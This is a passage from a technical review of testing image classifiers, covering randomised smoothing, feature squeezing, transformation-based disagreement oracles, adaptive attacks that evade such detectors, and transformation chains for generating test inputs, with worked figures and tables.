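The last column suggests that the noise never helped. It seems to help at first in the third column, the measure Gao and colleagues use, because that column leaves out inputs the classifier got wrong before any attack, and the noise increased their number. The apparent benefit disappears as retraining and voting restore accuracy.

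Experiments on real networks show the same pattern. BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in a row, made attacks harder before the network was fine-tuned on transformed images. After fine-tuning, accuracy on ordinary images rose above 90%, and the attacks succeeded nearly every time. These experiments used at most 6 of BaRT's 25 transformations and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

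They also found that many older defences had too little randomness to hinder even a standard attack. Random resizing and padding failed on every image against an attack that did not account for randomness and used 200 gradient calculations, compared with 30,000 in the earlier adaptive attack.

The proof applies only to the toy problem, and the researchers say that fully understanding DiffPure would take much more work. They also accept that random transformations hinder an attacker who knows little about them and can make only a few queries.

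### Randomised smoothing

One use of random noise comes with a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier that works well on noisy images into a new one that takes a vote. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

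In this formula *g* is the voting classifier, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. If the leading label has a probability *p* above one half, no change smaller than the radius *R* can alter the result of the vote:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For *p* = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with *σ* = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

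To see why, suppose the model labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "stop sign". The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary with every other label on the far side. If 10% of the copies land beyond it, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the photograph. An attacker must move the photograph that far to bring the "stop sign" vote down to 50%, and at least that far for any other boundary.

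The guarantee doesn't depend on keeping the noise secret or on the attacker being unskilled, so a better attack cannot overturn it. It also fits the invariance argument, because the vote doesn't have to create robustness. In the toy problem, voting with noise centred on zero certifies exactly the distance from an input to the threshold, and the undefended classifier was already robust up to that distance.

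Its first limit is that the radius is measured in the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that was correct, with a guaranteed radius of 0.5, on 49% of images. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.5 evenly over the 150,528 values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value changes by about 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a third of a brightness step. The ImageNet tests of DiffPure let every value change by up to 4 steps, which allows an L2 change of about 6. Fog or a rotation usually changes an image even more.

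*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) says that other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes, and also mentions a line of negative results about smoothing.

Another problem is the amount of computing required. Nobody can calculate *p* exactly, so the program estimates it from a finite number of copies, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes. Suppose all the copies agree and the tester wants 99.9% confidence. With 1,000 copies, *p* is at least 0.9931 and the radius for *σ* = 0.5 is 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times as much computing less than doubles it. Certifying the 12,630 test images in the German traffic sign dataset with 1,000 copies each would take 12.6 million runs of the model.

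Smoothing also lowers accuracy. A larger *σ* gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it hides more of the picture, which makes the vote less decisive. The 49% figure compares with about 76% for an ordinary ImageNet network that is not under attack, although the two figures measure different things. The guarantee is only that the label will not change, so a vote that is wrong on the original photograph stays wrong throughout the radius.

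### What a tester can assume about a transformation

Based on the 2017 results, a tester can expect these operations to disrupt many adversarial examples made without them in mind, which is how most test generators make their inputs. If the label changes after compression, something about the input or the model is fragile, but an input whose label stays the same may still be adversarial, because an attacker who knows the operation can make a change that survives it.

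An operation designed to preserve an image's content does not always do so. A crop of 90 by 90 pixels covers only 16% of a 224 by 224 image and can miss the sign entirely, and a diffusion model can redraw the sign. In the 2017 experiments, the retrained networks lost 6 to 11 points of accuracy on transformed images with no attacker present. Before interpreting a changed label, the tester should run the operation on ordinary, labelled photographs and count how often it turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

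How often a transformation changes a model's labels also depends on the model's training. A network trained on JPEG-compressed images has learned to ignore compression, so compressing suspect images will probably change few of its labels, right or wrong. An operation absent from the training data is likely to change more labels, some of them only because the network was not trained on it.

If the transformation is part of the product, the tester's attack has to target the whole system, *f(g(x))*, and take *g* into account. Robust accuracy measured on *f* alone, or with adversarial examples saved from before the defence was added, can be tens of percentage points too high.

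## Using defensive transformations as test oracles

A defensive transformation can help a tester find a model's wrong answers even if it does not correct them, as long as it changes wrong answers more often than right ones. The tester compares the model's outputs before and after the transformation. Security researchers developed this method to detect attacks, and most of the evidence about it comes from their experiments.

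### The disagreement score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the input *x* and record *p(x)*, the list of probabilities it gives to the classes.
2. Apply the transformation *T* and run the model on *T(x)*.
3. Compute the disagreement score, which is the distance between the two lists.
4. Flag *x* as a likely failure if the score exceeds a threshold *τ*.

A common choice is the L1 distance, which adds up the differences for all classes:

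$$s(x) = \sum_c \left|p_c(x) - p_c(T(x))\right|$$

If the model's output is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for a photograph and (0.20, 0.75, 0.05) for its compressed copy, the score is 0.70 + 0.70 + 0 = 1.40. The largest possible score is 2, which occurs when the model assigns a probability of 1 to one class before the transformation and to another class after it.

The tester can set the threshold without any examples of failures. For example, the tester can run 1,000 ordinary photographs through the same procedure and choose a threshold that only 50 of their scores exceed. The false alarm rate on similar photographs will then be about 5%.

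The rule behind this oracle, that compressing a photograph should barely change the output, is a metamorphic relation. Unlike in the earlier examples, the tester chooses compression because it disturbs an adversarial change more than it disturbs the content of the picture. DeepTest, by contrast, adds fog because cars drive in fog. DeepTest also looks for errors on the changed copy, whereas here the tester suspects the answer for *x* and uses the copy only for comparison.

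A high score is weaker evidence than a changed label. If the output goes from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), the score is 0.96 although the label stays the same. If it goes from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the label changes but the score is only 0.04. The earlier bound on error rates is based on changed labels, so it does not apply to flags, and the tester has to measure how often flagged inputs are failures.

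When a test input is a small change to a labelled seed, the seed's label is a better oracle than the disagreement score and needs no second run. The score is more useful when there is no trusted label, such as for photographs collected during deployment, images from a generative model, or variants altered so heavily that the correct label may have changed.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) built the best-known version, feature squeezing, from three simple operations called "squeezers". They argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that an attacker can exploit the surplus.

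The first squeezer reduces the number of colour levels, as in the defence described earlier. The second, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window. If a 2 by 2 window holds the values 12, 13, 14 and 250, the result is 14, because Xu and colleagues take the larger of the two middle values. This removes a single bright pixel added by an attacker. The third, non-local smoothing, finds similar patches in a wider area of the image and averages them, which cancels noise but keeps edges.

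Each squeezer works best against a different kind of attack. On handwritten digits, reducing the image to pure black and white restored the correct label on every example from a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that changes many pixels slightly. It restored none from a version that changes a few pixels a lot. Median smoothing was better against the second version. Since a defender does not know which attack to expect, Xu and colleagues computed a score for each squeezer and used the largest:

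$$s_{\text{joint}}(x) = \max\left(s_1(x), s_2(x), s_3(x)\right)$$

They set the threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary images in one half of their data exceeded it, then measured the results on the other half. The adversarial examples came from up to eleven attack settings, with 100 starting images for each:

| Images | Squeezers | Threshold | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary images flagged |
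|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, median, non-local | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, median, non-local | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

A tester cannot copy a threshold from another project, because a score of 0.5 would be highly suspicious for a digit but unremarkable for a colour photograph. Median smoothing alone lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%, so the network went from right to wrong on at least one ordinary image in twenty. A threshold that tolerates 5% false alarms has to lie above most of those images' scores. Stronger squeezing can make the oracle useless. When CIFAR-10 images were reduced to one bit per colour, the threshold rose to 1.9997 and the detector flagged only 1.3% of successful attacks.

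Combining squeezers helped most on the digits, where the best single squeezer flagged 90.3%. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing alone flagged 83.6%, and the other two squeezers added less than a point. One reason may be that the combined squeezers shared a threshold, so five-bit colour, which needed a threshold of 0.33 by itself, had to score above 1.14 in the combination. Xu and colleagues expected separate thresholds to work better.

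Detection rates also varied widely between attacks, which the averages do not show. On CIFAR-10, the joint detector flagged at least 98% of the Carlini-Wagner examples, but only 21% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and 55% from its iterative version. The iterative version is nearly the same as PGD, which many testers use to generate adversarial examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that the detector more often misses these simpler attacks because they make larger changes, and the squeezers work better on small ones.

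### How feature squeezing fared against stronger attacks

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining weak defences produces a strong one, and found that attackers who knew the defences could still defeat the combinations with little distortion. To attack feature squeezing, they added a penalty to the Carlini-Wagner attack when the model's outputs differed before and after squeezing, so that it searched for an image the model misclassified the same way in both cases. According to Xu and colleagues, the attack succeeded on every digit.

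Xu and colleagues repeated the attack against their final detector, which had a much lower threshold. It succeeded on 68% of digits when any wrong label counted as success, and on 44% or 24% when the attacker wanted a particular label. Many of the images looked strange. When the researchers clipped each pixel's change to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, success fell to 1% or less. An attack designed to search within that limit might do better than one whose changes are clipped afterward. They ran this test only on digits.

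An attacker does not even need to know about the squeezers. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used standard attacks and simply demanded more confident errors. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting, *κ*, for how far the wrong class's raw score must exceed every other class's score. They raised it and counted how many of 100 images fooled the model without triggering the detector. For attacks that could aim at any wrong label, the results were:

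| Images | *κ* = 10 | *κ* = 30 | Higher *κ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 64% | 87% at *κ* = 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32% | 78% | 96% at *κ* = 50 |

These results are consistent with the low success rate under clipping. On the digits, the largest change to any pixel in the successful attacks at *κ* = 40 averaged 0.83, far above the limit of 0.3, though Sharma and Chen consider the images only slightly distorted to the eye. On CIFAR-10, the largest change at *κ* = 50 averaged 0.13, or about 33 brightness steps out of 255.

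The same was true of other detection methods. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten of them and found that many failed even against an attacker who did not know which method was in use.

### Detecting errors that nobody caused

Most of a traffic-sign classifier's errors do not come from attacks. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) proposed that a prediction's chance of being correct depends on how stable it is under natural changes that keep the image's content. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) tested one score on both attacks and natural errors (ordinary images that the model gets wrong).

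Their main transformation was a mirror image. Instead of the L1 distance, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_c p_c(x)\,\ln\frac{p_c(x)}{p_c(T(x))}$$

For the outputs in the earlier example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.75) + 0, or about 1.22. It has no upper limit, and it grows quickly when the probability of a class falls from a high value to almost zero.

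Bahat and colleagues measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Against attacks that did not take the detector into account, the mirror image reached between 0.94 and 0.98 in their comparison of transformations. Natural errors were harder to detect. The second column of this table uses only the probability of the model's top class, which requires no second run:

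| Images | Top probability | Disagreement after mirroring | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (small photographs) | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.875 |

For natural errors, the disagreement score was barely better than the model's own confidence (its top class probability). On two networks that had also been trained on adversarial examples, it was slightly worse. The trained detector did better by combining the model's raw class scores for the original and five transformed copies, but it needed labelled examples of right and wrong predictions. A tester who wants to find natural errors should compare any disagreement score with the model's confidence before committing to the extra runs. The errors were on ordinary test photographs, so the results provide little evidence about errors caused by fog or dirt.

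Bahat and colleagues found that mirroring still exposed errors in an ImageNet network trained on mirrored images, and CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without mirroring gave similar results. This eases the worry from the previous section that a model trained on a transformation will no longer react to it. They explain that such training rewards the correct label on each version separately, and does not force the outputs to agree on an image that the model gets wrong. They tested only mirroring in this way, so the result may not hold for compression or noise.

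Knowledge of the detector again made attacks much easier. With a threshold that flagged 1% of correct predictions, the detector missed 2% of ordinary attacks but all of the attacks that took the mirror image into account. Bahat and colleagues then sharpened the probabilities before comparing them, so that the score depended mainly on the top few classes. This stopped about half of the attacks that aimed at a particular label. The successful ones needed visible changes, on average about ten times as large as without the detector.

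### Choosing the transformation

In *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019), Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues explicitly treated the problem as metamorphic testing. They used four affine transformations (rotation, shearing, scaling and shifting), all of which keep straight lines straight. Their classifier sorted ImageNet pictures into 15 classes relevant to naval surveillance, such as submarines and lighthouses.

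Researchers applied each transformation in 60 small steps and recorded how much the probability of the original label changed at each step. A rotation of half a degree changed it by an average of 0.5 percentage points for ordinary images and 33 points for adversarial ones. They flagged an image if the change at any step exceeded the average for ordinary images by more than 1.5 standard deviations. Shifting worked best, flagging 93.7% of adversarial images and no ordinary ones. Rotation worked worst, flagging 79.3% of adversarial images with a 3% false alarm rate.

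Three of the four transformations produced no false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the rule. For the first shift, the cutoff would be 2.3 + 1.5 × 6.0, or about 11 points, but at least one ordinary image in the set used to calculate it moved by 75 points. A rule that allows 60 chances to exceed a cutoff should produce more false alarms than a single comparison, not fewer. All the adversarial images came from the fast gradient sign method, so the study cannot show whether the relations work for other failures.

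A wider comparison gave more modest results. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, tried nine kinds of transformation against three attacks on an ImageNet classifier. They used 120 test images for each attack and 360 ordinary ones. Six of the settings show the range:

| Transformation | Carlini-Wagner flagged | Fast gradient sign flagged | Repeated version flagged | False alarms |
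|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit colour | 100% | 41% | 9% | 33% |
| Median smoothing | 99% | 77% | 53% | 12% |
| Maximum smoothing | 96% | 71% | 88% | 21% |
| Rotation by −10 degrees | 96% | 74% | 58% | 10% |
| Mirror image | 99% | 80% | 41% | 12% |
| Enlargement by a tenth | 100% | 73% | 13% | 13% |

Nearly every transformation exposed the Carlini-Wagner examples, but none was reliable for all three attacks. The Carlini-Wagner examples were probably easier to expose because the attack keeps its changes so small that they tend to lie just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can move them back. The repeated gradient attack can continue after the label has changed, so its examples end up further inside the wrong class.

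Some of its examples were more stable than ordinary photographs. Under 4-bit colour, the average divergence was 0.014 for the repeated attack and 0.062 for ordinary photographs. A tester who sorted inputs by divergence, from highest to lowest, would tend to put those failures at the bottom of the list.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small network, AdvJudge, to combine the nine scores. It flagged 94% of the adversarial images, and 92% of the images it flagged were adversarial. The mirror image had the most influence on its decisions to flag an image, and colour reduction had the least. AdvJudge treated disagreement after adding noise as evidence that an image was ordinary, which suggests that it learned patterns peculiar to the three attacks it trained on. The test used the same three attacks, so it does not show how AdvJudge would handle a new one.

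The networks in all these studies were designed in 2017 or earlier, so testers of newer models need to measure detection and false alarm rates again.

### How many flagged inputs are real failures

Half the images in Liu and colleagues' test were adversarial. A test generator usually produces a much smaller share of failures, so a flagged input is less likely to be a real failure.

Suppose a generator makes 10,000 inputs and the model fails on 300 of them. An oracle flags 90% of the failures, which is 270. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,700, which is 485. The tester gets a list of 755 inputs, and only 270 of them, or 36%, are real failures. In general, if *π* is the share of inputs that are failures, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate, the share of flagged inputs that are real failures is

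$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}$$

The published rates give similar or lower figures for the same 10,000 inputs. AdvJudge's false alarm rate of about 8% follows from the two percentages above:

| Oracle | Detection | False alarms | Inputs flagged | Real failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90% | 5% | 755 | 36% |
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% | 681 | 43% |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 732 | 35% |
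| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% | 1,066 | 24% |
| AdvJudge | 94% | 8.2% | 1,075 | 26% |

Reporting 755 failures would overstate the true number by a factor of two and a half, but the list is very useful for choosing which inputs to inspect. At ten seconds each, a person needs about two hours to inspect the 755 inputs and almost 28 hours to inspect all 10,000. The list contains nearly twelve times as many failures as a random selection of 755 inputs, which would contain only about 23.

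Lowering the false alarm rate usually improves the list of flagged inputs more than raising the detection rate. With a 1% false alarm rate and the same 90% detection rate, 74% of flagged inputs would be real failures, compared with 38% with a 5% false alarm rate and perfect detection. But a higher threshold reduces both rates, so the tester has to decide how many real failures to miss in exchange for a shorter list.

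The real false alarm rate may also be higher than the one used to set the threshold. A threshold based on clear photographs does not account for the dark, blurred and tilted images that a generator produces. A model may read these correctly but with less confidence, so a further disturbance can change the output a lot. If the false alarm rate on such images is 15% instead of 5%, the list grows to 1,725 inputs and only 16% of them are failures. The tester can reduce this problem by generating variants from seeds with known labels and setting the threshold on the variants that the model reads correctly.

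### Why strong detection claims deserve suspicion

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it is to detect an adversarial example than to classify it correctly, even though a detector only has to reject it. The result applies to detectors that either label an input or reject it. Such a detector is robust on an image *x* at distance *ε* if it labels *x* correctly and, for every change to *x* of size up to *ε*, either gives the correct label or rejects the input.

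Any such detector can serve as a classifier that never rejects and is robust at half the distance. Given an input *x̂*, which an attacker may have moved by up to *ε*/2, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects *x̂*, search all inputs within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

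The search always finds an input, because the unaltered image *x* lies within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is also within *ε*/2 of *x̂*, and therefore within *ε* of *x*. The detector never accepts an input with a wrong label within that distance, so the label of the found input is correct.

The same argument applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at *ε*/2 yields a detector robust at *ε*. Neither construction is practical, because searching every nearby input would take too much computation.

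The result still provides a check on published claims. One detector's reported results implied 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9. If that held for every attack, it would give a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had results that implied a classifier better than the best known at the time. One of the 12 was feature squeezing, whose results implied 67% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 54% for the best known classifier.

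The claims could still be true, since unlimited computation might allow much more robust classifiers, though Tramèr argues that the main limit seems to be the amount of training data. A simpler explanation is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Xu and colleagues' 85.9% may be accurate for the attacks they ran but far above what the detector would achieve against the worst possible change. For detectors with mathematical guarantees, where no such gap can arise, the results fit the theory closely. The best detector had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 37% at a distance of 8 brightness steps, and the best classifier had 39% at 4 steps.

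### What changes when nobody is attacking

Much of this criticism matters less to a tester who is looking for failures in bad weather or with worn cameras. The high success rates of attacks designed with knowledge of the detector do not apply to such failures. Tramèr's result also concerns the worst change within a given distance, and a tester can accept an oracle that misses that change if it finds most of the failures the generator produces. Defenders once hoped the transformation would be secret, random or hard to differentiate, but this tester does not need it to be.

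A tester who wants to measure robustness against attackers does not get this relief, and should rely on seeds with known labels instead.

An oracle that compares a model's predictions before and after *T* cannot detect errors that are stable under *T*. If a sticker covers half of a speed limit sign and the model reads 30 as 80, compression leaves the sticker in place and the model will probably read 80 again. The model will probably also repeat its error if a whole type of sign was mislabeled in the training data. Bahat and colleagues' weaker results for natural errors fit this explanation, since many natural errors come from the content of a picture and not from a fragile pattern laid over it. Adding more transformations helps only if one of them disturbs the cause of the error.

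The search can also move towards errors that the oracle does not detect, even though nobody intends it to. Sharma and Chen's attack used no information about the squeezers, but still evaded them by searching for more confident errors. A test generator that keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed does the same thing. A tester can avoid some of this by saving the first failing input on each search path as well as the last.

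Using the disagreement score as the goal of the search causes the opposite problem, too many false alarms. The generator looks for inputs with high scores, and these include images that the model reads correctly but whose transformed copies it misreads. For example, the search might find signs so small that smoothing erases the number. The false alarm rate measured on ordinary images then no longer applies. Using one transformation to guide the search and a different one to judge the results makes false alarms less likely, provided that the two do not damage the same details.

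Repeated repair can also hide the remaining errors. Suppose that 200 of the 300 failures disappear under compression and 100 do not. The oracle flags most of the 200, and the developers retrain the model on them. The next round produces few flags, which looks like success, but all 100 stable failures may remain.

Checking unflagged inputs at random takes a large sample to be informative. In the example with 755 flags, 30 failures remain among 9,245 unflagged inputs, so a sample of 300 would contain one of them on average, and none 38% of the time. Running the oracle on failures already known from labelled seeds is more efficient. With 200 such failures, a measured detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The tester should calculate the rate separately for each generator and each kind of change, since Liu and colleagues' results for a single transformation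 ranged from 9% to 100% depending on the attack.

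## Using defensive transformations to generate tests

A compressed copy of a photograph can also be a test input, if the tester checks whether the model's output for it is correct. Researchers have tried generating tests by applying such transformations singly and in chains. Three further uses are proposals that combine methods described earlier: comparing a model with and without its defence, using a purifier to make generated images more realistic, and using smoothing certificates to decide where a search is unnecessary. The evidence for these methods comes from other uses, so a team that combines them should measure whether the combination helps.

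### Single transformations, and how strong to make them

Several defences resemble changes that images undergo in ordinary use. Websites compress photographs, lenses blur them, sensors add noise in poor light, and most classifiers rescale every image to a fixed size. A model that misclassifies a sign after mild compression has a fault that matters even if nobody attacks it. Image quilting doesn't resemble any ordinary change, so a failure on a quilted image is much less informative.

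The tester also has to decide how strong each change can be before the label becomes doubtful. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases this limit on human performance. If a change does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's.

They did not set the limit on the transformation's own settings, because the same setting can affect two photographs differently. Extra brightness can improve a dark picture and ruin a pale one. They measured the visible change instead:

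$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x, x')$$

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains in the altered copy, and equals 1 when nothing is lost. Hu and colleagues set Δ_v to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image.

About 2,000 people then looked at images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. For each transformation, the researchers sorted the images by Δ_v and found the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals:

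| Transformation | Limit on Δ_v, ImageNet | Limit on Δ_v, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not tested |

The limits differ between the two datasets, and Hu and colleagues warn against reusing them for other kinds of image. A traffic-sign team would also need its own experiment because telling 43 signs apart is harder than telling a car from other objects. A blur that leaves a car recognisable can make a 30 sign look like an 80.

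The limits may also be too generous. People gave 5,000 answers per transformation, but the researchers divided these among many levels of change, so a small fall in accuracy could go unnoticed. Because each limit is based on average accuracy, some images within it may still be unreadable.

A model passes if, with 95% confidence, its accuracy on images altered within the limit is no lower than on the originals. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, did not pass for Gaussian noise; its accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. This is weak evidence of a fault, because with the same uncertainty, a model that classified noisy and clean images equally well would not have passed either. A second version of the test, which needs no labels, checks whether the model keeps its predictions as often across the whole permitted range as it does on barely altered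 images.

VIF suits changes that degrade an image without moving its contents, such as blur and noise. For rotation, shifting and rescaling, a tester can narrow the range of settings by eye, as Merlo and colleagues did. A team that knows its equipment can also use that equipment's settings. For example, if the car's camera saves images at JPEG qualities between 70 and 90, those are the qualities to test first.

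### Chains of transformations

Changes often occur together, as when a moving camera blurs a dark scene and software then compresses the picture. Ten transformations make 45 pairs and 120 triples. With five strengths each, there are 1,125 versions of the pairs and 15,000 of the triples. Testing all 15,000 versions on the 12,630 GTSRB test images would take about 189 million runs of the model.

The order of the changes can also matter, because blurring a compressed image gives a different result from compressing a blurred one. The 216 combinations of three changes counted earlier become 916 if the order can vary. A tester can avoid most of the extra cases by applying lens blur, then sensor noise, then compression, as happens in the real equipment.

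One way to deal with the large number of chains is to search for harmful ones. *HOMRS* (Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh, 2021) used a genetic algorithm to choose sets of five chains, with up to three transformations in each chain. The algorithm favoured sets that activated many neurons, contained chains with different effects inside the network, and changed the model's prediction on many images. The transformations were rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing, blur and contrast, but a tester could add compression and noise.

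The search runs once, on a sample of images, and the tester can then apply the chosen chains to any number of new ones. This table shows the share of images on which at least one of the five chains changed the prediction:

| Images | Chains chosen by the search | Random chains |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76% | 21% |
| House numbers | 43% | 18% |

On new test images, the chosen chains reached 78% and 41%, so their effect was not limited to the sample used to choose them. When every chain is counted separately, the chosen chains changed about 32% of predictions on digits and 16% on house numbers, compared with 6% for random chains on both.

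The evaluation compares the result of a long search with an average random set. Comparing that result with the best of as many random sets as the search evaluated would show how much the genetic algorithm adds.

It is also unclear how many of the changed predictions were errors, because Tambon and colleagues judged validity by the model's certainty. They measured this by running the model repeatedly with random neurons switched off, and rejected a chain if it left the model certain about too few images. But a model can be certain about a 5 that has turned into a 6, or uncertain about a readable sign at dusk. The check rejected three of the 30 random sets for digits, and these had changed the most predictions of all the random sets, which suggests that unreadable images can inflate the count.

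A search for harmful chains leaves the tester knowing little about the other combinations. Arif and colleagues built TestifAI to estimate the model's accuracy on all of them. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on every single change and every pair, at every strength.
2. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict accuracy from the strengths.
3. Use the forest to predict accuracy for combinations of three or four changes.

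Changes can interact, and the results for pairs give the forest evidence of how they do. If changes acted independently, multiplying a model's scores under each change would be enough to predict its score under all of them. A model that scores 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate changes would then score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three. With three changes, the tool measures 15 single changes and 75 pairs, and predicts 125 triples. With four, it measures 170 single changes and pairs, and predicts 1,125 larger combinations. It also stops testing a combination early once the results settle.

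In tests on four image tasks and one language task, the tool predicted accuracy averaged over groups of combinations with an error below 7%, and it needed 60 to 80% fewer runs of the model. For CIFAR-10 under noise, brightness changes and JPEG compression, every prediction was within 5 percentage points of the measured accuracy. Predictions were less reliable for a traffic-sign classifier under darkening, video coding errors and blur, though the number of runs fell from 2.7 million to 458,000.

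The forest can overestimate accuracy under severe combinations, because its predictions are averages of the results in its training data and cannot fall below the lowest of them. If the worst pair leaves the model at 50% accuracy and a third change lowers it to 30%, the prediction will be at least 20 points too high. Arif and colleagues found that adding some measured triples to the training data improved the forest's predictions.

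The saving matters most for slow models. At the speed Zhang and Sui reported for their traffic-sign fuzzer, 2.7 million runs would take less than two hours. By contrast, Arif and colleagues took about 47 hours to test a language model on every combination of three changes to 1,000 pairs of questions.

### Proposal: compare the model with and without its defence

If a product applies a transformation *g* before the model *f*, a tester can treat *f(x)* and *f(g(x))* as two systems and look for photographs that they classify differently. Like DeepXplore, the search could raise the probability of the original class in one system while lowering it in the other. If *g* has no usable gradient, a fuzzer can search using only the outputs.

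As in any differential test, a disagreement means that at least one of the two systems is wrong. This holds even if *g* erases the sign, since the defended system is then at fault. A person labels the photograph to find out which system erred. The transformation has helped if the undefended model is wrong and done harm if the defended one is. When *g* is random, the tester should repeat the run several times, because a single disagreement may be due to chance.

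The same comparison on randomly chosen photographs can measure what the defence does to accuracy, with very little labelling. Suppose the two systems disagree on 300 of 10,000 photographs. After labelling those 300, the tester finds that only the defended system is right on 180, only the undefended one is right on 90, and neither is right on 30. When the systems agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the remaining 9,700 photographs cannot affect the difference in accuracy:

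$$\frac{180 - 90}{10{,}000} = 0.9 \text{ percentage points in favour of the defence}$$

If each label takes ten seconds, the labelling takes 50 minutes instead of almost 28 hours. The calculation does not give the accuracy of either system, because the tester never sees the errors that both systems make. It also does not work for photographs found by a search, because they are not a random sample.

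The closest evidence for this idea comes from Ben Braiek and Khomh, who found digits on which a network and its less precise copy disagreed. A tester should expect fewer disagreements if developers trained the model on transformed images.

### Proposal: use a purifier as a filter

A diffusion purifier could make unrealistic generated images more realistic. The tester would run the model on each purified image and keep the test if the model still fails.

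Purifying a test image can remove the failure it triggers, because purifiers are designed to remove the patterns that cause failures. If the model reads the purified image correctly, the original failure may have depended on a faint adversarial pattern, which still matters to a team worried about attackers. If the model also fails on the purified image, the cause is more likely to be something visible, such as glare. The tester should therefore keep both images and record which ones the model misreads.

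The purifier can also change which label is correct. If it redraws a blurred 80 as a clear 30, a model that outputs "30" is correct, but an automatic comparison with the seed's label reports a failure. People need to label the purified images without being told the original class. A purifier trained mostly on daylight photographs may also brighten a sign at dusk, which removes the condition under test.

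Purifying ordinary photographs that the model classifies correctly can reveal some of this damage. If the model then misclassifies 50 out of 1,000, the purifier causes errors on about 5% of such images. Using less noise would probably lower that figure, but would also leave more of the unrealistic detail.

### Proposal: use certificates to skip searches

Randomised smoothing certifies a distance within which no change to an image can alter the smoothed model's label. If that label is correct, there is no reason to search for misclassifications within that distance.

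For example, take a sign of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1, and a certified L2 radius of 0.64. An attack that can change every value by up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps can move the image by at most

$$\frac{2}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.43$$

This is less than 0.64, so PGD can't succeed under that limit. At 8 steps, the largest possible distance is 1.74, so the tester still has to search. Seeds with the smallest certified radii are a sensible place to start.

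The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, and the ordinary model inside it may fail well within the certified radius. At 99.9% confidence, about one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong, so a few spot checks are still worthwhile.

Certificates are of little use for changes in weather and lighting. Brightening every pixel of the sign by just 3 steps moves the image by 0.65, which is outside the certified radius.

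### When one transformation does every job

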